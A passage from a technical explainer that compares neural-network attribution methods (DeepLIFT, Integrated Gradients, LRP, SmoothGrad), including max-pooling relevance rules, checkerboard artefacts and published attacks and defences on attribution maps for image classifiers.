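The fraction p / (p + q) is also the share of the interval on which the gate is open, so the secant slope is the gate's average value between z′ and z. Integrated Gradients also takes an average, but of the whole network's gradient along a path between two inputs.

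The two kinds of averaging agree on the example network. Take the baseline (1, 2) and the input (3, 1), between which the first output rises from 3 to 5. The number entering a goes from −3 to 1, so its secant slope is ¼. Unit b is open at both ends, so its slope is 1. The factors are

x1: ¼ + 1 = 1.25
x2: −2 × ¼ + 1 = 0.5

Since x1 rose by 2 and x2 fell by 1, the Rescale scores are (2.5, −0.5), which sum to 2.

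For Integrated Gradients, the straight path from (1, 2) crosses the border x1 = 2·x2 at (2.5, 1.25), three quarters of the way along. The gradient is (1, 1) before the border and (2, −1) after it, which again gives an average of (1.25, 0.5) and scores of (2.5, −0.5). This average also lies in the Clarke subdifferential at the crossing point because it is a weighted combination of the two gradients.

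None of this gives the local slope at (3, 1), where the gradient for x2 is −1. The factor of 0.5 describes the whole path from the baseline, and *a*'s gate is closed for most of that path.

The agreement holds for every network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. When the input moves along a straight line at constant speed, the number entering each unit also changes at a constant rate. The share of the path on which a gate is open therefore equals the share of the interval between z′ and z that lies above zero, so the secant slope equals the average gate that Integrated Gradients uses.

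### Two networks that compute the same function

With a second layer, the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these networks:

F = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
G = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

They give the same output for every input. If x1 is at least 1, both subtract 1 from it, and if x1 is smaller, both outputs are 0. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0.

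| Method | Scores for F | Scores for G |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

In F, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, so the slope is ½ and the factors are (½, −½). In G, the input to the ReLU on x1 − 1 goes from −1 to 2, with slope ⅔, and the input to the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, with slope 1. The factors are therefore (⅔, −1).

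Along the straight path in G, the input to the outer ReLU starts at 0, dips to −⅓, and then climbs to 1, so the outer gate is closed for the first half of the path. The secant slope depends only on the end points, so it doesn't reflect the dip. For positive inputs, the true gradient is always either (0, 0) or (1, −1), and any average of these has the form (s, −s). Rescale's factors for G, (⅔, −1), don't have this form. They are therefore not an average of the network's gradients, even though Rescale gets them by multiplying factors that are each an average of one unit's slopes.

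Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule does not hold for secant slopes. The rule does hold for the formula they print, which has one variable at each step, because the intermediate change cancels. The problem arises when a unit has several inputs. Its secant slope then describes the effect of all the inputs changing together, but DeepLIFT applies that slope to each input separately.

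Sundararajan and colleagues call the broken property implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs should get identical attributions. They argue that training from different starting weights can produce different final weights for the same function, and that this shouldn't change the attributions. Gradients have this property wherever they exist, because they depend only on the function. Integrated Gradients has it too, except when its path runs along a kink and the result depends on the software's convention.

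F and G work differently inside, and an explanation of a network may reflect that. But an attribution map has only one score per input, so someone who sees a 2 instead of a 1.5 can't tell whether the difference comes from the function or from where the network subtracts its 1.

The failure gets worse if we subtract one network from the other. F − G is always zero, so neither input affects it, yet Rescale gives the inputs scores of (−0.5, 0.5). These scores still satisfy completeness because they sum to zero.

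Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, split a network's output into effects of single inputs and effects of groups of inputs. They list DeepLIFT's Rescale rule among the methods that assign every effect in full, and only to the inputs involved. That can be true of one layer, but F − G has no effects to assign. Sarpong and Commey mark Rescale as implementation invariant in one table and, more accurately, as only conditionally invariant in another.

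*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the finding that both DeepLIFT and LRP lack the property. Whether LRP lacks it depends on the rule. The basic rule equals Gradient×Input in ReLU networks if biases keep their share of the relevance, so it gives (3, −1) for both F and G. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives (2, −0.5) for F but (4, −1) for G.

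### How close are Rescale and Integrated Gradients in practice?

Ancona and colleagues put these methods into a common form that makes their differences easy to see. Each runs a backward pass with some factor at the nonlinearities, then multiplies the result by a difference in the inputs.

| Method | Factor at a nonlinearity f | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | f′(z) | input |
| Basic LRP rule | f(z) / z | input |
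| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) | input − baseline |
| Integrated Gradients | f′(z), with the resulting gradient averaged over the path | input − baseline |

The LRP factor, f(z)/z, is the slope between the points on the activation function's graph at 0 and z, provided that f(0) = 0. Some methods for language models use the same ratio for GELU. A sigmoid equals ½ at zero, so its ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01, although its slope never exceeds ¼. In experiments by Ancona and colleagues, LRP failed to give meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus activations.

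All four methods, including Rescale and Gradient×Input, give the same attributions in a ReLU network without biases when the baseline is all zeros. Every unit is zero at that baseline, so the secant slopes equal the gates. They all give (6, −1) for the first output of the example network at (3, 1).

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale matches Integrated Gradients at any single layer, and describes Rescale as a layerwise version of Integrated Gradients. F and G show why the match doesn't extend to the whole network. Integrated Gradients applied layer by layer follows a straight line between the two sets of activations at each layer, but the actual activations can follow a bent path, as with the dip in G.

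Sarpong and Commey also credit Ancona and colleagues with showing that the two methods coincide when the input is close to the baseline. Ancona and colleagues don't state this, but it holds inside a linear region, where no gate switches between the two points and both methods reduce to the gradient times the change in the input. This has little bearing on practical use, where the baseline is usually a black image.

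Ancona and colleagues tested how well the scores of random sets of features predict the change in output when those features are removed. They used 1,000 samples per dataset and tested small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger Inception V3 on ImageNet, and text classifiers. They found that Rescale and Integrated Gradients were very highly correlated, so they consider Rescale a good and faster approximation of Integrated Gradients.

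The exception was an LSTM, a recurrent text model that multiplies signals together. Ancona and colleagues use the function ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2) to show that Rescale can lose completeness. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, the output is 2. If the multiplication keeps its ordinary derivative, Rescale gives (2, 2), which sums to 4. Integrated Gradients gives (4/3, 2/3), which sums to 2.

### Positive and negative contributions

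Rescale and Integrated Gradients also share a weakness in that both can assign zero attribution to an input that affects the output. For example, the minimum of two numbers can be written as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, both methods give attributions of (0, 1). All the attribution goes to the smaller input, even though setting either input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

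DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, splits the change in z into a positive part and a negative part. It credits the positive part with the average of its effect when added first and its effect when added after the negative part, and it credits the negative part in the same way. These credits are the two parts' Shapley values. In game theory, a participant's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders of joining.

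For the minimum, the ReLU receives +3 from x1 and −1 from x2:

positive part: ½ × (3 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 0) = 2.5
negative part: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 3) = −0.5

Subtracting these from x1's direct contribution of 3 and x2's of 0 leaves 0.5 for each input.

On the example network at (3, 1), with a zero baseline, RevealCancel gives attributions of (5, 0) for the first output and (1, 2) for the second, so x1 gets some credit for the second output, whereas Gradient×Input gave it none.

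The DeepLIFT paper calls it misleading to give all the credit for a minimum to the smaller input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference for sharing credit somewhat subjective, since only the smaller input is critical. Both views have merit, because sharing credit better predicts the effect of removing an input, while crediting only the smaller input better predicts the effect of small changes.

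In a simulation in the DeepLIFT paper, a network read artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters, and one of its outputs had to detect whether a sequence contained binding patterns for both of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. This output resembles a minimum because both patterns are necessary. Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less for this output, but RevealCancel never did. However, RevealCancel produced noisier scores when applied to the convolutional layers, probably because it can assign credit at units that never became active. According to *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), the DeepLIFT software later defaulted to Rescale on convolutional layers and RevealCancel on fully connected ones.

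RevealCancel also did best on MNIST, where the researchers erased up to 157 pixels to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They erased pixels by setting them to the baseline value, so the test favoured a method that approximates the effect of removal. Integrated Gradients did about as well as Gradient×Input, which the researchers took as a sign that saturation is uncommon on MNIST.

DeepLIFT's handling of signs also explains why its maps still depend on the class. In a linear layer, a negative weight moves positive relevance into the negative part and negative relevance into the positive part. Under Rescale, both parts have the same factors, so adding them together restores the ordinary signed weights.

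Sixt and colleagues tested this by altering DeepLIFT so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The altered method's maps converged to a single direction about as fast as those of the z+ rule. The theorem about non-negative matrices predicts this for the positive part. It also covers the negative part, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The theorem does not prove that the unaltered method avoids this convergence, so the evidence for that remains experimental.

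### The choice of baseline

Every score in this section describes what changed between the baseline and the input, so a different baseline can give different scores. The table shows the first output of the example network at (3, 1). Rescale and Integrated Gradients match in every row.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Scores at (3, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (6, −1) | 5 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 |
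| (5, 0) | 10 | (−4, −1) | −5 |

The score for x1 is negative in the last row because x1 is below its baseline value, and lowering it reduced the output. The choice of baseline can also change the sign of a score in larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which a zero baseline and an average-image baseline gave Integrated Gradients scores of opposite sign for most features.

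Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and whose output is near zero. A near-zero output isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions computed from that baseline would reflect the alteration. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest black partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, which is a reason about the map's appearance rather than about the model.

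For text, the reference input is an all-zero embedding, which does not correspond to any real input. The DNA experiments used the expected frequency of each letter at every position as the reference, or averaged the scores over several references made by shuffling the sequence.

The image that a zero baseline represents depends on how the pixels are scaled. In the DeepLIFT experiments on MNIST, the background is zero, so the baseline is an image with no digit. Ancona and colleagues rescaled the same images so that the background is −1 and the strokes are 1, so their zero baseline is a uniform mid-grey. They call zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice.

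Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers omit the baseline from their report or present the result as the one correct attribution. This is fair when the user has a particular comparison in mind, such as a scan before and after treatment. But someone who only asks why a network chose a class has not specified a comparison, and black, grey and noise baselines can each give a different map without any of the maps being wrong.

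## What should be passed back through max-pooling?

A secant slope suits a unit with one input, such as a ReLU. A max-pooling unit has several inputs, so a backward rule also has to divide the signal among them. In a window with the entries 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, for example, the rule has to set the share that each of the four entries receives.

### Ways to divide one maximum

The true derivative and the original version of LRP both send everything to the winner, which gives shares of (1, 0, 0, 0).

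These shares are correct for small changes. Raising the first entry by 0.05 raises the maximum by 0.05, while raising the second by 0.05 leaves the maximum unchanged. But removing the first entry lowers the maximum by only 0.1, because the 0.9 becomes the new maximum, so a score of 1 overstates the effect of removal by a factor of ten.

Shapley shares, which RevealCancel also uses, measure the effect of removal more broadly, because they average each entry's effect over all orders of adding the entries. Suppose absent entries count as 0. Any of the three nonzero entries can raise the maximum from 0 to 0.2. Each comes first among the three in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of 0.2, or about 0.07. The first two entries split the next 0.7 equally for the same reason, and only the winner can add the last 0.1. The shares are (0.52, 0.42, 0.07, 0).

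The shares depend on the value given to absent entries. If that value is 0.5, the maximum rises only from 0.5 to 1, and the shares become (0.3, 0.2, 0, 0).

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe the main alternative used with LRP, which shares relevance in proportion to the entries:

relevance of entry j = relevance of the pooling unit · xⱼ / (sum of the window)

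The window sums to 2.1, so the shares are (0.48, 0.43, 0.10, 0). Each share is the entry's contribution to the sum, scaled so that the shares add up to the maximum. The rule therefore treats max-pooling as scaled-down sum-pooling.

A smooth relaxation gives yet another answer. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) rewrites clustering models as networks with soft pooling layers, whose output is close to the minimum or maximum but has no kink. A standard soft maximum is

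(1/β) · log(sum of exp(β·xⱼ))

where a larger β brings it closer to the true maximum. Lowering every entry by the same amount lowers this function by exactly that amount. The paper uses this straight-line behaviour to choose a root point for a Taylor expansion, and the resulting shares are proportional to exp(β·xⱼ). With β = 5, they are (0.61, 0.37, 0.01, 0.004). They are also the probabilities that each entry would win if we added independent noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the entries.

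| Rule | Shares for (1.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | (1, 0, 0, 0) | How does the maximum respond to a small change in this entry? |
| Shapley | (0.52, 0.42, 0.07, 0) | How much does adding this entry raise the maximum, averaged over all orders? |
| Proportional | (0.48, 0.43, 0.10, 0) | What fraction of the window's sum is this entry? |
| Soft maximum, β = 5 | (0.61, 0.37, 0.01, 0.004) | How often would this entry win if the entries were noisy? |
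| Removal, one at a time | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | How far does the maximum fall without this entry? |

### Two rules with the same description

People also divide the gradient, rather than the relevance, in proportion to activation, which is a different rule. Kim and colleagues offer this rule as an optional step in RectGrad, to smooth the rough maps that its thresholds produce. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article about interactive displays of what a network detects, uses it on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, because max-pooling would otherwise fill the displays with checkerboard patterns.

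In both cases, the gradient factors for the window are (0.48, 0.43, 0.10, 0), and a later step multiplies the gradient by the input or activation. If that multiplication happens at the window, the scores are (0.48, 0.39, 0.02, 0), which sum to 0.88 instead of 1. The LRP version is complete because it gives every entry, including the one at 0, the same factor, which is the maximum divided by the sum (0.48).

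The maximum rises by 0.01 whether all four entries rise by 0.01 or all grow by 1 percent, and the true derivative predicts this in both cases. The gradient version is correct when the entries rise by 0.01, since its factors sum to 1, but it predicts 0.0088 when they grow by 1 percent. The LRP version is correct for the 1 percent growth but predicts 0.019 when each entry rises by 0.01.

Neither version is the gradient of any function. For two entries, the gradient version uses x1/(x1 + x2) and x2/(x1 + x2). The first changes with x2 at the rate −x1/(x1 + x2)², and the second changes with x1 at the rate −x2/(x1 + x2)². These rates would have to be equal for a gradient, but they are equal only when x1 = x2. The LRP version fails the same check.

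The soft maximum does better here because its shares are its exact gradient and we can bound its difference from the true maximum. For a window of four entries, it exceeds the true maximum by at most log(4)/β, or 0.28 when β is 5.

### The jump when the winner changes

For max(x1, x2), winner-takes-all has the same jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as Integrated Gradients. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that every LRP rule that passes relevance only to the winning entry has such a jump, including the z+ rule, which stays continuous when a ReLU switches. When the winner changes, all the pooling unit's relevance moves from the paths through one entry to the paths through the other. This causes a jump unless the unit has no relevance or both entries would pass relevance down to the inputs in the same way.

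In a convolutional network, the second exception nearly holds much of the time. Neighbouring entries of a window are computed from overlapping patches of the image, so a change of winner should mostly shift relevance by a few pixels. This fits the earlier finding that faint noise barely changed z+ maps, even though the z+ rule also passes relevance to the winner. So the jumps are probably a modest problem for whole images, at least at that noise level.

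Montavon and colleagues nevertheless treat continuity as a basic requirement: nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations. They measure violations by the largest change in the map relative to the change in the input. Their example writes the maximum of two positive numbers as a ReLU network:

½·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ½·ReLU(x2 − x1) + ½·ReLU(x1 + x2)

(They put one more ReLU around the whole expression, which changes nothing here.) The gradient still jumps at x1 = x2, but the scores from the z+ rule no longer do. At (1, 0.9), the first term is 0.05, and all of it goes to x1. The second is 0, and the third is 0.95, which the rule divides into 0.5 for x1 and 0.45 for x2. The scores are therefore (0.55, 0.45), which equal the Shapley shares for two entries.

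This agreement depends on the formula used for the maximum. If we write the same maximum as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), the z+ rule gives (0.1, 0.9), so most of the credit goes to the smaller entry. With a single max-pooling unit, the rule gives (1, 0). The function is the same in all three cases, so the z+ rule's continuity in the published example comes from how the network computes the maximum.

Proportional sharing removes the jump whatever lies below the pooling layer. Between the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), the shares for max(x1, x2) only move from about (0.503, 0.497) to (0.497, 0.503). But it also gives credit to entries that currently have no effect. In the window (1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), the three losers receive 73 percent of the relevance, yet all three could drop to 0 together without changing the output. Shapley shares give them almost as much, 67.5 percent, but with the justification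 that any one of them would matter if the winner were absent.

Proportional shares also change when they shouldn't. Adding 1 to every entry of the original window and subtracting 1 after pooling doesn't change the function, but the shares become (0.33, 0.31, 0.20, 0.16). Negative entries distort the shares more. For (1, −0.9), the sum is only 0.1, so the shares are 10 and −9. The rule is therefore safe only where pooling follows a ReLU or another operation that keeps the entries nonnegative.

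Shapley shares avoid both difficulties if the value used for absent entries shifts with the other values, and computing them only requires sorting the window. But applying them window by window does not produce Shapley values for the whole network, because gates and winners in the layers above can change when an entry is removed.

Montavon and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem by using sum- or average-pooling in networks that will be explained with LRP. Each input's proportional share is then its actual contribution to the pooled value. This advice is sound for new models but doesn't help explain an existing one that uses max-pooling.

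### Checkerboards in the gradient

A typical max-pooling layer has non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows, so three of every four positions receive nothing in the backward pass. Suppose an even signal of (1, 1, 1, 1) reaches a row of four windows with two entries each. Average-pooling would return ½ everywhere, but max-pooling might return (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1), which jumps between neighbouring positions depending on which entry in each window was largest.

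Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, trace the checkerboard patterns in their final-layer gradient and guided backpropagation maps to the max-pooling just above that layer. They also find that smoothing Integrated Gradients maps afterwards works well in their localisation tests.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with Fourier analysis, which splits a map into coarse and fine patterns. They averaged the strength of the patterns at each frequency over 1,000 images, then fitted a straight line to strength against frequency. A steep downward slope means the map is mostly coarse, and a slope near zero means it contains a lot of fine detail. Gradient-based maps had more fine detail than maps from methods that alter the image and measure how the output changes.

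As the gradient passed backwards through a ResNet50, its share of fine detail jumped at each max-pooling layer and stayed fairly stable in between. An untrained ResNet50 showed the same jumps, while the gradient in a version with average-pooling had much less fine detail. That version also replaced the strided convolutions, which skip positions to shrink the image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of max-pooling.

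The results for VGG16 are cleaner because its convolutions don't skip positions. There too, max-pooling added fine detail, and average-pooling reduced it below the level found after the convolutions. Moving the max-pooling windows by one position, so that they overlapped, also reduced fine detail. Increasing the step from two positions to four made little difference. Muzellec and colleagues report that the effect accumulates with depth.

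Their repair, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before the attribution method uses it. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method, using 1,280 images, and tested it on 1,280 others. Their score is insertion minus deletion. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image in order of attribution and measures how quickly the class probability rises. Deletion removes pixels in the same order and measures how long the probability stays up, so a lower deletion score is better.

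| Method on ResNet50 | Score before filtering | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The best method that alters the image scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.89 seconds for the filtered saliency map. Filtering helped much less on a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, raising the saliency map's score from 0.09 to 0.10.

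Some improvement was to be expected, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise this same score and could have chosen not to filter at all. When they repeated the test with random noise in place of the removed pixels, filtering improved the insertion half of the score but worsened the deletion half. For the saliency map, insertion rose from 0.27 to 0.37 and deletion worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. For Gradient×Input, insertion rose from 0.23 to 0.33 and deletion worsened from 0.08 to 0.11.

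In their control experiment, a random map of scattered pixels had a deletion score of 0.138, close to the 0.127 of a real saliency map, while a random smooth blob scored 0.205. Scattered maps therefore get better deletion scores even when they contain no information. The two random maps had similar insertion scores, 0.179 and 0.187, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the gains in insertion. The filtered maps do seem better at finding the regions the classifier needs.

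### The same pattern without a kink

Strided convolutions produce checkerboards too. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across an image two pixels at a time. Exactly one weight multiplies each pixel, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every four and 1 at the rest.

Herdt and colleagues tried three ways to remove this pattern from maps computed at hidden layers. The first changes only the backward pass. It shifts the gradient by zero or one position along each axis and averages the four results. In the example, every pixel then gets (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = ½. The second runs the convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averages the outputs, which changes the network's predictions. The third, a bilinear surrogate, replaces each strided convolution except the first with an ordinary convolution,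 a smooth shrinking step and another ordinary convolution. They trained these new layers to reproduce the output of the layer they replaced and left the rest of the network unchanged.

The table gives their DeepLIFT results relative to the original network. Total variation measures how much neighbouring values in a map differ. The insertion and deletion figures are averages over hidden layers of three ImageNet classifiers.

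| Change | Total variation | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ResNet34 accuracy (originally 73.29%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass only | −13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% | 73.29% |
| Averaged forward pass | −17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% | 53.25% |
| Bilinear surrogate | −10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% | 73.12% |

As with FORGrad, the backward change and the surrogate improve insertion slightly and worsen deletion. Deletion's bias towards scattered maps could partly explain this. Herdt and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that strided convolutions make some pixels count for more in the original network, whereas the surrogate relies on pixels more evenly. If they are right, the smoother maps omit real differences in how much each pixel matters to the original network.

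### Is the checkerboard an artefact?

Muzellec and colleagues call the fine patterns artefacts for two main reasons. First, untrained networks have them too, so training did not create them. Second, a filtered gradient is almost as good as the full gradient at predicting how the output changes when the image changes, while a zero, shuffled or random gradient is much worse.

The comparison with untrained networks shows that the pattern comes from the architecture, but the architecture is part of the function that a network computes. Even an untrained network with max-pooling responds only to the largest value in each pooling window. The prediction test is stronger evidence, though its result depends on which image changes it includes. It calculates the predicted change by multiplying the gradient at each pixel by the change in that pixel and summing the products, so fine detail in the gradient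 contributes only when the image change also has fine detail.

In the four-entry window, for example, a filter that averaged the gradient completely would replace (1, 0, 0, 0) with (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). If all the entries rise by 0.04, both gradients correctly predict a rise of 0.04 in the maximum. If only the second entry rises by 0.04, the true gradient correctly predicts no change, but the filtered one predicts a rise of 0.01.

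So the checkerboard is a true property of the function, and filtering it out gives wrong answers about single pixels. In max-pooling, though, the gradient is exact only until another entry becomes the maximum, which happens in this window once the largest entry falls by more than 0.1. For larger changes, a more even map can predict better. The strided convolution, by contrast, is linear, so its gradient of −1 stays correct however much the pixel changes.

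Losing this detail is probably worth it for someone who wants to know which part of a photograph a classifier relies on. The bilinear surrogate raises a harder problem because its maps are true gradients of a different network. Its accuracy is within 0.2 points of the original's on all three ImageNet models, but its gradients are visibly different. Two networks can agree on almost every photograph and still respond differently to small changes in one, so similar predictions alone do not justify treating one network's gradient as the other's.

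## Does smoothing the kinks still explain the original network?

The bilinear surrogate has less erratic gradients because it is a different network. Smoothing methods also change the function, rounding off its kinks and taking the true derivative of the result. The attribution map is then the exact gradient of the smoothed function, at least in the limit, but how closely that function relates to the original network remains an open question.

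### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to an image n times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy, and averages:

map(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + σuᵢ)

Each uᵢ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, and σ sets its strength. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that a σ of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range usually gave good maps, and that averaging over more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference.

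As n grows, the map approaches the gradient of a blurred network f_σ, whose output at x is the average of f(x + σu) over the noise. Lei, Pong and colleagues (2024), in *Subdifferentially polynomially bounded functions and Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order optimization*, prove a formula for this gradient that covers ReLU networks:

∇f_σ(x) = (1/σ) · average of f(x + σu)·u

The right-hand side contains only the network's outputs, not its derivatives. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same smoothed gradient, whereas the Rescale rule can give them different attributions. The library's choice of ReLU′(0) also has no effect on the smoothed gradient.

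All this requires averaging the signed gradients. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer ImageNet pictures from absolute values, but the result depends on whether the software takes them before or after averaging. If half the copies give (2, −1) and half give (1, 1), taking absolute values after averaging gives (1.5, 0), while taking them before gives (1.5, 1). Smilkov and colleagues also applied the noise to guided backpropagation, which made its maps more coherent. But averaging over noise cannot turn those maps into gradients, because a Gaussian blur never completely erases a nonzero pattern. If a rule's factors are inconsistent with each other before the averaging, they are still inconsistent afterwards.

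In the example network, noise on the inputs makes the gate of a open some of the time. The number entering a is x1 − 2·x2, and the noise gives it a standard deviation of √5·σ. If p is the probability that the gate is open, the smoothed gradient of the first output is

(1 + p, 1 − 2p)

provided σ is small enough that the other gates stay open. At the kink (2, 1), p is ½ for any symmetric noise, which gives (1.5, 0). The table shows what happens at (2.1, 1), just on the open side, where the true gradient is (2, −1) and the output is 3.2.

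| σ | Smoothed gradient at (2.1, 1) | Output of the blurred network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (2.00, −1.00) | 3.20 |
| 0.1 | (1.67, −0.35) | 3.25 |
| 0.3 | (1.56, −0.12) | 3.42 |

With σ = 0.1, the output has moved by 1.5 percent and the score for x2 has lost two thirds of its size.

### Where the averaged gradients come from

In optimisation theory, the set of answers that this kind of averaging can give is called the Goldstein subdifferential. For a point x and a radius δ, it contains all averages of the gradients (or Clarke subdifferentials, at kinks) found within distance δ of x. The border nearest to (3, 1) is 0.45 away. If δ is smaller than that, the set contains only (2, −1), and if δ is slightly larger, the set is the whole segment from (2, −1) to (1, 1).

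*Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Lin, Zheng and Jordan, 2022) proves that if the noise is uniform over a ball of radius δ, the gradient of the blurred function always lies in this set. Gaussian noise can be any length, so a little of it always falls outside the ball, and the result holds only approximately.

This guarantee holds but is weak for images, because a standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 pixel values. If they range from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves the image a distance of 0.1 × √150,000, or about 39. Turning a black patch of 22 × 22 pixels white moves it about as far. So the map is guaranteed to average gradients from a neighbourhood large enough to include images with part of the object painted over.

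The fluctuating derivatives that motivated SmoothGrad appeared under invisible noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, much smaller than the visible noise SmoothGrad averages over. They are a good reason to average over invisible noise, but they don't by themselves justify the larger noise level, which Smilkov and colleagues chose by looking at the maps.

A narrower blur stays closer to the network but lets the gradient change more sharply. Lin and colleagues bound both effects for a function whose slope is at most L. Blurring over a ball of radius δ changes the output by at most δL, and the blurred function's gradient changes at a rate of at most a constant times L√d/δ, where d is the number of inputs. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) proves that neither ball nor Gaussian noise allows a better trade-off in general.

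An averaged gradient can also differ from every gradient that went into it. If we hold x1 at 2 and change x2 from 1 to 1 + t, the first output is 3 + |t|, so moving x2 in either direction raises it. The smoothed gradient still gives x2 a score of zero, because the slopes of 1 and −1 cancel.

### Maps that an attacker can choose

Jumping gradients are also a security problem. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can imperceptibly alter an image to turn its attribution map into almost any picture they choose, while the classifier's output hardly changes. In one example, the map contained text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

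They start from an image x and a target map, and use gradient descent to find an altered image x′ that minimises

‖map(x′) − target‖² + γ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second holds the outputs in place, and γ weighs one against the other. Gradient descent needs the derivative of the map, which is a second derivative of the network. For ReLU that is zero wherever it exists, so they replaced ReLU during the search with a rounded version called softplus,

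softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

which gets closer to ReLU as β grows. They then tested the finished images on the original ReLU network.

Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six attribution methods on VGG-16, using 100 images for each: the gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. The manipulated maps closely resembled the target maps, which came from other images. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Attacks on three other architectures worked about as well.

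Their explanation is geometric. The images for which the network gives the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to keep the output fixed has to move along this surface, and the more sharply it bends, the faster the gradient changes direction. The surface of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp creases.

The example network has such a crease wherever x1 equals 2·x2. An attacker can move the input from (3, 1.49) to (3, 1.51), which reverses the sign of x2's score but leaves the output unchanged.

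For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the gradient's direction between two points on the surface is at most

β · C · (distance between them along the surface)

where C depends on the weights, and the gradient must not get too close to zero in the area. The β comes from the second derivative of softplus, which is at most β/4. Halving β halves the bound. But C may be enormous, and the theorem gives no bound for ReLU itself, where β is infinite.

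The LRP maps attacked in the experiment use the z+ rule in every layer but the first. These maps don't jump when a ReLU switches, though they do jump at VGG-16's max-pooling layers. The attack still worked on them, so having no jumps at the ReLUs is evidently not much protection.

### Explaining a softplus network instead

As a defence, Dombrowski and colleagues propose keeping the ReLU classifier for predictions but computing the map on a copy that replaces ReLU with softplus, using a β of about 1. This mostly restored the original maps. An attacker who knows about the defence can attack the softplus copy directly, but they found that much harder. SmoothGrad protected about as well but needed 10 to 50 passes instead of one.

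They also prove that the two kinds of smoothing agree for a single ReLU unit if the input noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution close to a Gaussian. The slope of softplus at z, 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals the probability that the unit is active when the noise is added. For deeper networks, they report only that the maps look similar.

The softplus copy's map may differ from the original network's because the copy changes the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Unlike the maps from many gradient substitutions, it is a true gradient, but of a network with different activations. Replacing all four ReLUs in the example network with softplus at β = 1 changes the first output at (2, 1) from 3 to 3.95, and the gradient there is (1.19, 0.16). With β = 10, the output is 3.07 and the gradient is (1.50, 0.00), the same gradient that SmoothGrad gives.

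The error builds up with depth because softplus is always larger than ReLU. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) shows that a chain of n softplus functions turns an input of 0 into log(n + 1)/β. With 13 functions and β = 1, the output is about 2.6, whereas a chain of ReLUs would return 0.

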